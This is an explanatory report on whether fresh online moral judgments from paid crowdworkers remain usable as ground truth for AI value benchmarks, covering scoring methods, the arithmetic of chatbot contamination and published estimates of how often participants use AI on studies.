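# Will Fresh Online Moral Judgments Remain Usable as Ground Truth for AI Value Benchmarks?

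## Why do value benchmarks need new moral judgments from people online?

A human-referenced value benchmark scores an AI model by how closely its answers to moral or value questions match people's answers. The people's answers are the human reference, which researchers also call the ground truth. Some references come from old surveys or internet forums. Others are fresh online moral judgments, which are new answers from participants whom researchers recruit online, usually for pay. Since late 2022, these participants have had easy access to ChatGPT and its rivals, so the answers they submit may not be their own.

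### From one scenario to a score

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had 374 participants on Prolific, an online marketplace for research volunteers, rate short scenarios from −4 (worst) to +4 (best). In one scenario, someone closes the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in. The average rating was −2.36, with a standard deviation of 1.78, so people agreed that the act was bad but differed a good deal on how bad. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged −3.47 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Judged against the human ratings, the model's ratings of this item were 1.11 points too harsh on average and far too uniform. To get an overall score, a researcher averages such gaps over all the items or correlates the human averages with the model's.

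Most benchmarks use simpler answers than a nine-point scale, and then the choice of human reference starts to matter a lot. Suppose 100 participants say whether closing the door was wrong, and 80 say yes (these numbers are invented). A benchmark with a majority label records "wrong" as the correct answer. A model that answers "wrong" gets full marks, and the 20 dissenters disappear. A benchmark with a distribution as its reference keeps the 80–20 split. The researcher puts the question to the model 100 times, counts the answers, and takes the distance between the two shares:

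Δ = |P(human says "wrong") − P(model says "wrong")|

If the model answers "wrong" 99 times out of 100, Δ is |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19, where zero would be a perfect match. The same model has no error under the first method.

When a question has more than two ordered options, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Asked how much priority the US government should give to education spending, 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority", 34.0% the next option down, 8.2% the third and 3.9% the last. A model that always answered "a top priority" would match the majority, but its distance from the public's answers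 would be about 0.62 steps (0.34 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3).

The best-known majority-label benchmark is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built from more than 130,000 examples in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs, wrote many of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Some longer scenarios came from Reddit. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had 500 ETHICS items relabelled, each by three people from a pool of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority on 88 to 89% of items. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, which suggests that majority labels can measure little more on clear-cut items.

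Distributions of human judgments seem more useful as references on contested items. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and strangers judge who behaved badly. The best single models had an average gap (Δ) of 0.25, but the GPT models' gap rose to about 0.34 on dilemmas that split the commenters nearly in half. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for organ allocation, in which models can look aligned in easy cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a smaller reference, the share of 132 unpaid volunteers who would break a moral rule in each of 20 scenarios.

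A model's score also depends on how researchers prompt it and sample its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with World Values Survey answers and found that both choices changed the results significantly. A researcher can rerun a model under ten different prompts in an afternoon, but can only fix bad human reference data by finding people and asking again.

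### Why old answers run out

Reusing archived moral judgments is cheap, and researchers still do it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), for instance, takes its human data from an earlier team's public repository. But language models learn from text on the public web, which includes public repositories, and a model trained on the scenarios and answers can reproduce those answers from memory.

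Russo and colleagues tried to avoid testing models on posts that were already in their training data. They took only posts from the second half of 2024, later than the training data of the models they tested, and had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised. A model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on the forum's 2024 posts, so the same posts may not be suitable for testing newer models.

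Schröder and colleagues tested more directly whether familiarity with old items affects models' ratings. Earlier work had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and human ratings over 464 published scenarios. Schröder's team changed a word or two in 30 of these scenarios, which altered the meaning but left the text nearly the same. In the elevator scenario, the elderly neighbour became an elderly mosquito. The average human rating rose from −2.36 to +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.47 to −3.28.

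The mosquito item is silly, people disagreed about it even more than about the neighbour, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by late-2026 standards. A frontier model might handle the swap well. But checking that would require asking people about the mosquito first, because the archive had no answers about it.

Opinions also change. Within about two decades, Americans went from mostly opposing same-sex marriage to mostly supporting it, and a benchmark fixed at the start of that period would now penalise a model for describing the country correctly. OpinionQA could become outdated in the same way because it is a fixed selection from Pew's surveys, and Pew continues to run new ones.

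Some dilemmas are also new. A survey from 2015 can't help decide whether a man wrongs his sister by sending her a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote. Researchers who want to test models on unfamiliar cases therefore have to recruit participants. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), for example, used novel scenarios alongside published ones and had 590 Prolific participants compare the quality of moral answers.

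### What "ground truth" means in morals

The ground truth in a moral benchmark is a record of what certain people judged at a certain time, which does not establish what is right. In most of machine learning, by contrast, ground truth is a fact that someone has checked, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, and describe the model's task as predicting widespread moral judgments. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" and deny that it is moral ground truth.

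The distinction between describing people's moral judgments and prescribing them is easy to lose. Delphi was a model trained to pass moral judgment on everyday situations, using 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated American crowdworkers. Its paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), presents the data as representing people's morality without endorsing particular judgments as correct. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics still objected because presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment blurred that distinction.

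On the descriptive reading, the benchmark is supposed to record what each participant thinks, so an answer copied from a chatbot contaminates it even if the answer is good. Schröder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. A participant who copies a chatbot's verdict on the elevator may well submit a more careful judgment than their own, but the benchmark then has a false record of what that person thinks. Worse, a model that scores well against a reference full of such answers has partly matched other models.

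### Where the answers come from

Researchers find participants through two kinds of panel. An opt-in panel, such as Prolific or MTurk, is a pool of people who signed themselves up. It is fast and cheap to use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who collect free text from crowdworkers and found that 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used MTurk. For a probability-based panel, the organisation draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers the population and invites only those people. Pew's American Trends Panel, the source of OpinionQA, is probability-based.

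Random invitation makes it hard for one operator to enrol fifty fake members. It doesn't stop a real member from asking ChatGPT what to say, because whether or not a panel invites people at random, its members mostly answer online, at home, with nobody watching.

To run a paid study on an opt-in platform, a researcher typically builds a questionnaire and posts it with a fee, an expected duration and any conditions for entry, such as country or age. The platform shows the study to members who qualify. A member accepts, follows a link, answers in their own browser, and returns to the platform with proof of completion. The researcher reviews this completed study, called a submission, and either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it.

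Researchers who notice chatbot text in their data don't always remove it. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed such text. Of these, 25 had excluded it, 17 had rejected submissions, and six had left suspect answers in with no special treatment. These figures concern free-text answers, and researchers can't check a numerical rating such as −3 for suspicious wording as they can with free text.

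### How AI gets into the data

Data meant to record human judgment is contaminated when it includes answers that an AI system supplied or materially shaped during the task. This is true whether or not participants were allowed to use AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also count affected submissions regardless of permission in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They found assistance in only about 1% of the submissions they observed, but over half of the affected ones involved choices, ratings or other bounded responses (answers from a fixed set, or exact answers). Moral benchmarks rely on this format, so tick-boxes alone do not prevent contamination.

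Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish three routes.

In partial mediation, a person gives an assisted response, taking some of the content from a chatbot. They might paste in the elevator scenario and ask how bad it is, or ask only for help wording a reason. Because chatbots tend towards the dominant patterns of their training data, Rilla and colleagues expect such answers to bunch around the middle of opinion and hide real disagreement. That would hurt distribution references most, since they are meant to record that disagreement.

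In full delegation, an AI agent (a program driven by a language model) completes the survey in place of the person. It opens the survey, reads the questions, clicks the boxes and writes the comments. Some agents briefly hand control back to their owner when a page requires proof that the user is human. Rilla and colleagues see a continuum between the two routes, and the same person can move along it from one study to the next. Open-ended answers in their own studies included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", which could have come by either route.

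Spillover can occur even when no AI is present, because participants who expect AI may change how they behave. For example, someone who suspects that the other player in a trust game is a bot may cooperate less or disclose less. This stretches the definition of contamination, since no machine supplied the answer, but the thought of one influenced it during the task. Spillover also makes the other two routes harder to prevent, because warnings and bot checks remind honest participants that AI may be present and so can cause the reaction the researcher wanted to avoid.

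*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) identifies the same three pathways and describes how risk varies by task and setting. Text-heavy tasks are the most exposed, cognitive tests in the browser are an emerging weak point, and supervised or identity-checked settings are safer. Moral ratings are hard to place on this scale. They involve little writing, which suggests low risk, but a participant can paste a scenario into a chatbot in seconds and only needs a single number back.

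Background influence is a fourth issue, and should be treated separately. Someone who has discussed family quarrels with a chatbot for a year may judge the elevator case differently as a result, even without a chatbot's help at the time. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their argument, classifies the after-effects of earlier chatbot use as spillover. That classification seems wrong for a benchmark. People have always taken moral views from parents, priests and newspapers, and a judgment influenced in this way is still the person's own. If the reference records what people judge, it should include such judgments, though agreement between people and models would be much less informative if the public learned its morals from chatbots.

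Both Lin and Rilla and colleagues go further and ask when using AI during a task should count as part of how people normally answer. That may soon be reasonable in a study of how people write emails. A value benchmark can't accept AI help as easily, because its purpose is to check models against judgments that don't come from models.

AI contamination of online moral data could develop in three ways. It could level off at a rate low enough and well enough known that benchmark builders can tolerate it or correct for it. It could grow until a cheap online sample no longer describes what people think. Or AI answers could become undetectable, so researchers couldn't tell whether a dataset was clean or ruined.

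## How much contamination would make moral judgments unusable?

How much AI contamination a benchmark can tolerate depends on how far the AI answers shift its results. Simple arithmetic gives the size of most of these shifts. Here, c is the share of answers in the human reference that came from AI, so c = 10% means one in ten.

### How AI answers inflate a model's score

Suppose a benchmark scores a model by how often it gives the same answer as a randomly chosen participant. The model agrees 70% of the time with people who answered for themselves, and 90% of the time with answers that participants took from a chatbot (both figures are invented). When the reference contains both kinds of answer, the benchmark measures a weighted average:

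measured agreement = (1 − c) × 0.70 + c × 0.90

Contamination adds c × (M − H) to a model's score, where c is the share of judgments that come from AI, H is the model's agreement with people, and M is its agreement with AI answers. For example, if H is 0.70 and M is 0.90, the score is 0.702 when c is 1%, 0.72 when it is 10%, and 0.76 when it is 30%.

The two extra points at 10% contamination are about the size of the standard error for a score near 70% on a 500-item benchmark. Adding items reduces sampling error, which is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but does nothing about contamination, which will usually raise the score.

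Contamination usually raises models' scores because M tends to be larger than H. On the ETHICS items that Machidon and colleagues had people relabel, the frontier models' labels agreed with one another even more than the human annotators' labels did. So a verdict that a participant pastes in from ChatGPT is probably the one Claude or Gemini would have given. There can be exceptions, such as Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google. Its agreement was only 0.505 on the utilitarianism items, where larger models did well, so a participant who relied on a model like that could lower the better models' scores.

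Benchmarks that use distributions have the same problem. If the AI answers are distributed like the tested model's own answers, the measured gap shrinks from Δ to (1 − c) × Δ. In the invented elevator example, 10% contamination would reduce the measured gap from 0.19 to 0.171. The Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same factor. At c = 100%, the model gets a perfect score because the benchmark compares it with itself.

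*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured inflation of this kind in a real labelling task. Annotators applied a codebook of 20 labels to quotes, and the researchers scored GPT-4 on 200 of those quotes using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked alone, and 0.79 on the same quotes against labels from people who had reviewed GPT's suggestions.

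That jump is far bigger than the ones in the invented example because everyone in the assisted group saw suggestions, which is close to c = 100%. If the effect scaled evenly, each 10% of assistance would add about three points, but F1 scores against majority labels may not scale that way.

### Worst cases when nobody knows what the AI answered

The inflation formula requires a figure for how the AI answers lean. Without one, a researcher can still calculate the largest possible error in the reference. Horowitz and Manski solved this problem for data errors of any kind in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), later published in *Econometrica* as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). Their main assumption is that the researcher knows an upper limit on the share of bad data.

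Suppose 60% of the answers to a dilemma say "wrong", and at most a share c came from AI. At one extreme, every AI answer said "wrong". Taking them out leaves 0.6 − c "wrong" answers among the 1 − c that are genuine. At the other extreme, no AI answer said "wrong", so all of the 0.6 is genuine. The share of genuine answers that say "wrong" must therefore lie between

(0.6 − c) / (1 − c) and 0.6 / (1 − c)

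If c is 10%, this range is 55.6% to 66.7%. If c is 20%, it starts at exactly 50%, so the researcher can no longer be sure that most people judged the act wrong.

This range only covers people who answered for themselves. It holds for the whole sample if the participants who used AI are a random subset with the same mix of opinions as everyone else. If they may differ, their own opinions are simply missing. Perhaps every AI answer said "wrong" while every participant who submitted one privately thought the act was fine. The true share then lies anywhere from 0.6 − c to 0.6 + c, and doubt about the majority begins at 10%. (Horowitz and Manski keep the word "contaminated" for the random case and call the other "corrupted".)

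It takes more contamination to cast doubt on a larger majority. If a fraction Q of the answers agree, the majority comes into doubt when the contaminated fraction, c, reaches 2Q − 1, assuming the respondents who used AI are a random subset. If they may not be, the threshold halves to Q − 0.5.

| Answers that say "wrong" | Majority in doubt from (AI users are a random subset) | Majority in doubt from (AI users may differ) |
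| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 45% |

The stricter column is probably the one to use, because people who use AI on surveys seem to differ from those who don't. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Janet Xu of Stanford and two co-authors. Participants who were newer to the platform, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI for help with writing. Those who never used it often gave moral reasons, such as calling it cheating. A benchmark of moral judgments can hardly assume that people who object to AI use on moral grounds have the same opinions as people who don't.

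*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) shows this difficulty with a moral question. Participants took a set of AI-detection tests and then rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. On MTurk, where failures were most common, the average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which did not differ significantly from the in-person average.

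Zhang and colleagues conclude that presumed AI responses can shift survey results, and here they nearly doubled the average. But people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do, so some of their high ratings may be sincere, even if an AI filled in the rest of the form. If so, deleting those ratings would leave a sample that disapproves of AI more than MTurk workers as a whole do. Filtering out AI answers removes false records, but it doesn't recover the opinions of the people who submitted them.

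These bounds are also only as reliable as the limit on c. Horowitz and Manski argue that all methods for handling bad data rely on such a limit, usually without stating it. They cite a 1986 work in which Hampel and colleagues put gross errors in routine data at 1 to 10%, long before people could use chatbots to answer surveys. The bounds have to cover those errors too, so a reference with no AI answers may still have a c above zero.

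### What simulations find

The bounds allow for anything the bad answers might have said. Simulations assume something more specific, and their results depend heavily on the assumption.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants to look for outsourced answers. They found a cheating rate of about 9%, then simulated an experiment with that much cheating. The simulated cheating reduced the observed effect by 10% and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%. In the version that Sehgal and colleagues cite, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations falls to 0.36 when 10% of participants use assistance.

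Dilution alone gives this result. If a tenth of the participants answer the same way whichever version of the experiment they see, the average difference between the versions shrinks by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so dilution accounts for a rise of about 23%. The cheaters also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants, and the extra noise from their answers could explain the rest of the rise.

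Dilution matters for moral benchmarks that check whether a model reacts to a change in a scenario as people do. When Schröder and colleagues changed the elderly neighbour at the elevator to a mosquito, the average human rating rose by 3.58 points and GPT-4o-mini's rose by 0.19. If one participant in ten had copied GPT-4o-mini, the measured human increase would have been 3.24 points, which would not change the conclusion. Dilution would matter more for a subtler change of wording that moved human ratings by 0.2 points, because researchers would already need a large sample to detect it.

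AI answers can also exaggerate an estimate. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick (2026) projected that an AI assistance rate of 4.4% would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. If 4.4% of answers are bad, a simple percentage can be off by at most 4.4 points. The projected error is over half of that maximum, so the AI answers would have to lean much further one way than the human answers they replaced.

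That projection needs some caution. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their sampling and analysis methods, and argues that routine quality checks would have lowered the 4.4%. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a conflict of interest, but the complaint about missing methods is valid either way. A lower rate would not by itself reduce the lean in the AI answers. With the same lean, a rate of 1% would give an error of about half a point.

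*How to stop the survey-taking AI chatbots that threaten to upend social science*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, makes a stronger claim. According to the Italian news agency AGI, it argues that contamination of 3 to 7% can invalidate a study's conclusions when the effects are small. Whether that is right depends on the kind of bad answers. If they only dilute an effect, 5% contamination shrinks it by a twentieth, which would rarely invalidate anything. If they all lean one way, 5% is enough to overturn a 55% majority. The claim therefore seems reasonable as a warning about what could happen, but not as a description of what 5% contamination usually does.

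In the keystroke study, the participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, where several items measure the same trait. Someone who pastes chatbot text into a comment box may be clicking through the ratings carelessly, without asking a chatbot about them. Careless ratings would mostly add noise and make every model look less human. In a dataset with both careless and chatbot-generated ratings, the two errors would partly cancel.

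### How AI moral answers differ from people's

The lean of the AI answers clearly matters a great deal, and researchers can find out something about it by asking chatbots the same questions. If chatbots say "wrong" with probability B, and a share c of the reference came from them, a researcher can solve for what the genuine answers were:

genuine share = (observed share − c × B) / (1 − c)

Suppose "wrong" verdicts make up 60% of a sample and a chatbot wrote 10% of all the verdicts (c = 10%). If the chatbot nearly always outputs "wrong" (B = 0.99), the share of "wrong" among genuine verdicts is 55.7%, close to the worst case. If it nearly always outputs "acceptable" (B = 0.01), that share is 66.6%, a larger majority than the one observed.

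Chatbots do tend to give the same answer nearly every time, as GPT-4o-mini did with its almost uniform ratings of the elevator scenario. Russo and colleagues found that on Reddit dilemmas where human commenters split almost evenly, even the best models often gave a single verdict repeatedly. The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their rationales, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common values in people's rationales.

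If participants used different chatbots, their answers would reflect the variety of human judgments better than if they all used the same one, but still poorly. Russo and colleagues tested something close to this by combining several models into a council. The council's average gap from human judgments was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the best single models, but its gap was still about 0.3 on the most divisive dilemmas.

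It is harder to predict which way the models will lean. They seemed lenient on the divisive Reddit dilemmas, where their default verdict was usually "Acceptable", but GPT-4o-mini was more than a point harsher than people about the elevator door. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and scenarios were different, but researchers can't correct a whole benchmark with one adjustment for leniency. They have to correct each item separately for whichever chatbots the participants were using, and those chatbots change every few months.

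Human and AI answers differ more consistently in tone. Xu and her co-authors compared AI answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. According to Zulkey, people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the AI answers were neutral and abstract. A benchmark built on contaminated text would therefore underestimate how hostile some people are, and might score a polite model as closer to the public than it is.

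People and models give nearly the same verdicts on clear-cut questions, such as the relabelled ETHICS items. But Machidon and colleagues found that they still differed in the moral grounds they chose for their labels. AI answers to such items would barely affect a benchmark that records only verdicts, but would distort one that also records reasons.

All of these comparisons use answers that researchers got by prompting models directly. A participant might instead type "I think he was a jerk, help me say why". Participants in Xu's survey most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Xu finds this less worrying than borrowing a chatbot's account of what other people think. A participant who only wants help with wording will usually submit their own verdict, so the rating may be fine even though the text is contaminated. The findings above are therefore best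 read as estimates for participants who let the chatbot decide.

The elevator ratings give an idea of what would happen if they did. With 10% of answers copied from GPT-4o-mini, the average would move from −2.36 to −2.47 and the standard deviation would fall from 1.78 to 1.72. At 30%, the average would be −2.69 and the standard deviation 1.58. Contamination is easy to miss because the remaining people vary so much that even this dataset would keep most of its spread. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of this kind of data, which looks human but is systematically distorted by the model.

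### How much each use can bear

The contamination rate that makes moral judgments unusable depends on the benchmark, so the same data can be good enough for one and useless for another.

Contamination is least likely to change majority labels on clear-cut items. If 95% of a large sample agree, the label stays the same, even under the strict bound, until AI supplies 45% of the answers. But many benchmarks have only a few annotators per item. With three annotators and contamination spread evenly, AI supplies at least two of the three answers, and so decides the label, on 0.03% of items at 1% contamination, 2.8% at 10% and 21.6% at 30%. Most of those labels would still be right if the items are easy. The usual quality check, discarding items on which annotators disagree, offers little protection because chatbots agree with one another, so contaminated items would pass more easily than clean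 ones.

Contamination distorts distributions more easily. Suppose people split evenly on a dilemma and chatbots call the act acceptable 95% of the time (an invented figure). The measured share then shifts by 0.45 times the contamination rate, or 4.5 points at 10% contamination. With 100 participants, the standard error is 5 points, so the shift exceeds it only when contamination is above about 11%. With 1,000 participants, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the shift exceeds it above about 3.5%. A researcher who recruits more participants to measure a distribution more precisely therefore also needs a lower contamination rate.

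For minority views, the acceptable level of contamination depends on whether the researcher wants to measure how common a view is or establish that anyone holds it. If 4% of people hold an unusual opinion and chatbots never express it, 10% contamination lowers the measured share to 3.6%, which is a small loss. But a researcher who finds an opinion in 4% of the answers can't be sure that anyone holds it unless c is below 4%, because AI could have supplied all of those answers. Contamination may also be concentrated in a small group. If AI supplied 1% of all answers, all of them within a group that makes up 5% of the sample, then a fifth of that group's answers are artificial. Xu's finding that AI use varies by race, sex and party suggests that a benchmark of group differences should estimate c separately for each group.

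Rankings of close models can fail at the lowest rates. Suppose model A agrees with people 71% of the time and with AI answers 80% of the time, while model B's figures are 70% and 90%. Model A is better, but model B gains more from contamination and overtakes it once c passes 9.1%. If A's true lead is only a tenth of a point, B overtakes it at about 1%. In general, when A leads by d in agreement with people and B leads by m in agreement with AI answers, the ranking flips at

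c = d / (d + m)

If both models agree equally with the AI answers, contamination narrows the lead without reversing it. The model most likely to benefit is the one participants copy from, or a closely related model. A lead of a tenth of a point would normally be too small to take seriously, but leaderboards still rank one model above the other.

The c in these calculations is a share of answers, but most studies measure AI use by participant or submission, which can give a much higher figure. Of the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 40% contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the first and last messages spanned a median of 29% of the study's duration. If 1% of submissions to a 40-dilemma survey involve AI, the share of contaminated answers is probably well below 1%.

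But those answers may not be spread evenly over the 40 dilemmas. Participants in Xu's survey often said they turned to AI when the instructions were unclear, and she adds that confused or frustrated people stop paying full attention. If confusing dilemmas have the same effect, the contaminated answers would be concentrated on the items where people are most divided, where a few such answers can change the result.

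## How often do paid participants use chatbots on studies, and is the rate rising?

Estimates of how often paid participants use chatbots run from about 1% to more than 80%. Researchers have counted different things, set different tasks, recruited on different platforms and relied on different signs of AI use. Nobody seems to have repeated the same measurement year after year, so differences between earlier and later figures don't reliably show whether use is growing.

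### Summarising tasks and self-reports

The first widely cited figures come from MTurk. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) paid workers a dollar to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a small language model to tell human from synthetic text, using 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before chatbots were common, and 320 generated with ChatGPT. This classifier got 99% of its test cases right. It rated 46% of the new workers' summaries as more likely synthetic than not, and 33% as synthetic with a stricter cut-off of 98% probability.

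Those percentages represent 21 and 15 of only 46 summaries, and their confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Their keystroke records slightly support the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

Four to six weeks later, a larger team gave the same kind of task to 161 people on Prolific. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Ribeiro (2025) estimated that 33 to 35% of the summaries were synthetic, depending on how they allowed for the classifier's errors. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had pasted text and 9% of the others. It had no information about pasting, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting something real. However,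 it classified nearly half of the summaries with pasted text as human.

In a second experiment, with 720 Prolific users, the classifier's estimate of chatbot use was 27.6% for the group that faced no restrictions. Requests not to use chatbots and technical obstacles lowered the rate in the other groups. The researchers later asked everyone whether they had used ChatGPT. Thirty-one people had left strong evidence of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in pieces of the ChatGPT web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

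Janet Xu and her two co-authors relied on self-reports alone. About a third of their roughly 800 Prolific users said they had used a chatbot to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey, about a quarter did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The one-third figure counts users over their whole time on the platform, and 40% of them had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours, so a "yes" could refer to one study out of hundreds.

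### Pasting and typing records from 2025

The highest figure for Prolific, 45%, deserves the least weight. Rilla and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that they had seen evidently AI-influenced answers in up to 45% of submissions. But a box in the same preprint shows that the number came from a pilot study with no bot protection, where 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, but anyone who copied a word to look it up was counted too. In the journal version, they say only that the copying and pasting suggest potential AI use. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added several bot checks, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

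Keystroke records can rule out some innocent explanations. Asher and colleagues got their 9% cheating rate from a script in three Prolific studies, with 928 participants, between May and July 2025. The script flagged participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it. The studies included measures to deter AI use, but 9% of participants still submitted answers that they apparently couldn't have typed.

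The 9% could be too low, because someone who retypes an answer from ChatGPT passes the test, or too high, because someone who gets the text from a friend or a website fails it. Asher and colleagues therefore describe the flagged answers as consistent with AI assistance or other outsourcing.

In July and August 2025, Zane Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. All were in the US and had approval rates above 98%. The researchers suspected AI use when a participant both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using AI.

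The 8% is only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. In two further Prolific groups of 50, one person was suspected of using AI in a ten-minute version of the survey, and nobody was in a version that asked people not to use AI. The MTurk result is 41 people out of 49, which is too many for sampling error to explain. About two in five MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

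Early in 2026, Westwood and Frederick estimated the rate of AI use at 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues report that the pair audited a single platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI. Rothschild and colleagues object that routine quality checks would have lowered the figure. That is a good reason not to treat 4.4% as the level of contamination in a finished dataset, but it matters less if the aim is to learn what participants do when nobody stops them. Asher and colleagues also found a rate of 9% in studies that tried to deter AI use, so ordinary precautions don't guarantee a rate below 4.4%.

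Rothschild and Gordon, the two critics with ties to Prolific, have not always downplayed the problem. They co-wrote the earlier Prolific study that found AI use in a third of summaries.

### What donated chat histories show

These researchers all inferred AI use from features of the text, how it was entered, or what participants admitted. Sehgal and colleagues instead looked at participants' conversations with ChatGPT.

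An unrelated study had already collected ChatGPT histories from Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least once a week. In July and August 2026, Sehgal's team asked 767 of these workers for their Prolific records as well; 425 agreed, and 408 had usable records. The team matched the start and finish times of each study with the times of ChatGPT messages for 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, leaving out any that lasted more than two hours.

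In 12,564 of these submissions, or 1.76%, the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing. Some of the messages had nothing to do with the study, so GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, used each exchange and the study's title to classify what ChatGPT had contributed. An exchange counted as assistance only if ChatGPT supplied an answer or materially added to one. Polishing an answer whose substance the participant had already written didn't count.

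By this measure, 7,100 submissions involved assistance. That is 1.00%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.32%.

In the same data, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT for assistance at least once. The two figures are compatible because the workers had done so many studies, about 1,750 each on average. If every worker had the same 1% chance of using ChatGPT on each study, 63% would have used it within their first 100 studies, and practically all of them by the 1,750th.

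The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, 5% of the sample, accounted for 64.1% of the submissions made with its help, and only 13.5% of workers used it on at least 2% of their submissions. Excluding those 21 people lowers the overall share of assisted submissions to 0.40%. These figures imply that even the 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their own submissions.

Of the submissions affected by AI assistance, 55.1% involved an answer that was supposed to be subjective or personal, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, and 52.2% involved knowledge or reasoning. Free-form answers appeared in 57.5% and bounded ones in 52.6%. (One submission can fall into several of these groups.) Researchers approved nearly all the affected submissions for payment, so rejection rates can't be used to measure how common AI use is.

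### Could the true rate be much higher than 1%?

Classification errors can't have hidden much chatbot use. The lead author checked the model's labels on 100 submissions and agreed with 88% of them, which is decent but leaves room for mistakes. But even if every overlapping conversation had been about the study, the rate would have been only 1.76%.

AI use missing from the donated histories is a bigger worry. Of the 408 donors, 76.5% used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those conversations. The histories would also miss use of a second ChatGPT account and, presumably, deleted conversations. If the donors used other services on studies as much as they used ChatGPT, the true rate would be close to 2%. To reach 9%, they would have needed eight times as much help from elsewhere as from the recorded conversations, which seems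 unlikely for people selected as regular ChatGPT users.

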